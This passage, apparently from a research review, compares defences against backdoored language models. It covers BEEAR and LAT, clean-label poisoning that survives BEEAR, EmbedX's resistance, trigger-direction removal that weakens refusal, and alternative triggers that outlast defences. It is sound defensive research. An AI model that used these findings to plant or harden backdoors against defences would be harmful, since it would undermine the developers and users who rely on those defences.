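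An adversary that must use the same perturbation on many prompts is weaker, but it may be more useful here because a backdoor trigger also works on many prompts. A perturbation fitted to a single prompt can exploit peculiarities of that prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues speculate that shared perturbations might better target the main mechanisms behind a bad behaviour and be easier to interpret, but they didn't test this.

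Later tests of BEEAR show that the shared shift works well against some backdoors and hardly at all against others. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of poisoning the training data. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to examples and changes their labels to the one the attacker wants. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds it only to examples that already have that label, which is harder to notice. On Llama-3.1-8B, BEEAR reduced the success rate of dirty-label backdoors from nearly 100% in most cases to an average of 17.3%, but clean-label backdoors still worked about 90% of the time.

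They used sparse autoencoders to look for the reason. In Gemma-2-9B, they examined the 60 features that contributed most to each backdoor. For dirty-label attacks, 27 to 35 of these were active mainly when the trigger met the poisoned model. For clean-label attacks, only 10 to 16 were, and more of the features also had a role in ordinary processing. A dirty-label backdoor therefore has something closer to a separate switch, which should be easier for a single shift to find. LAT might have the same weakness, but the study didn't test it. (One of its datasets is called LLM-LAT because it comes from Sheshadri and colleagues.)

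BEEAR's effectiveness also depends on the model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found it reliable on Qwen models but uneven on Llama models. On one small Llama model, attack success on AdvBench rose from 2% to 4% after BEEAR. The EmbedX attack, which limits how far the trigger moves the model's internal representations, was much more resistant to BEEAR, which suggests that attackers who expect this kind of defence can prepare for it.

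### When someone finds the trigger

LAT is less necessary when the trigger is known, because the developer can compare triggered and ordinary prompts directly. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) compute the average difference in activations between the two and edit the weights so that the chosen layers no longer add anything to the activations in that direction. Without further training, this reduced the average attack success rate across six backdoors from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma-3-4B and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen3-4B. Most of the fine-tuning defences they compared left average success rates between 28% and 69%, though they did not test LAT or BEEAR.

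The backdoor direction also overlapped with the directions that control refusal. In one test, removing the backdoor direction raised the rate of harmful answers by 14 points. Preserving four refusal directions reduced the increase to about 6 points. Anyone who removes a backdoor should therefore repeat the jailbreak tests afterwards, even if the backdoor was unrelated to harmful requests.

Disabling the trigger may still leave the backdoor usable. Abad, Franch and colleagues studied this in image classifiers in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026). They estimated the direction in which the original trigger moved the activations, then searched for "alternative triggers", which are different changes to the image that move the activations in the same direction and produce the attacker's label.

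The alternative triggers often worked after a defence had neutralized the original. Neural attention distillation reduced the original trigger's success rate on small photographs to between 7% and 10%, but alternative triggers still succeeded 63% to 85% of the time. BAN fine-tunes the classifier under adversarial perturbations of its neurons, so it is closely related to LAT. It reduced the original trigger's success rate to between 8% and 21%, but alternative triggers still succeeded 74% to 87% of the time.

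These percentages probably overstate how much of the backdoor survived. Abad and colleagues optimized a separate change for each image, and such attacks can fool classifiers that have never had a backdoor. Their search favours the backdoor's direction, but we can't tell from a high success rate alone how much the backdoor contributed. Language models might also behave differently, since an attacker can't adjust tokens as finely as pixels.

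The result still matters for LAT because Sheshadri and colleagues tested their models only with the original triggers. A follow-up could run a token search such as GCG on the same five models after LAT to look for other strings that bring back the harmful answers. Running the same search on models that never had a backdoor would show how many of those strings are ordinary jailbreaks.
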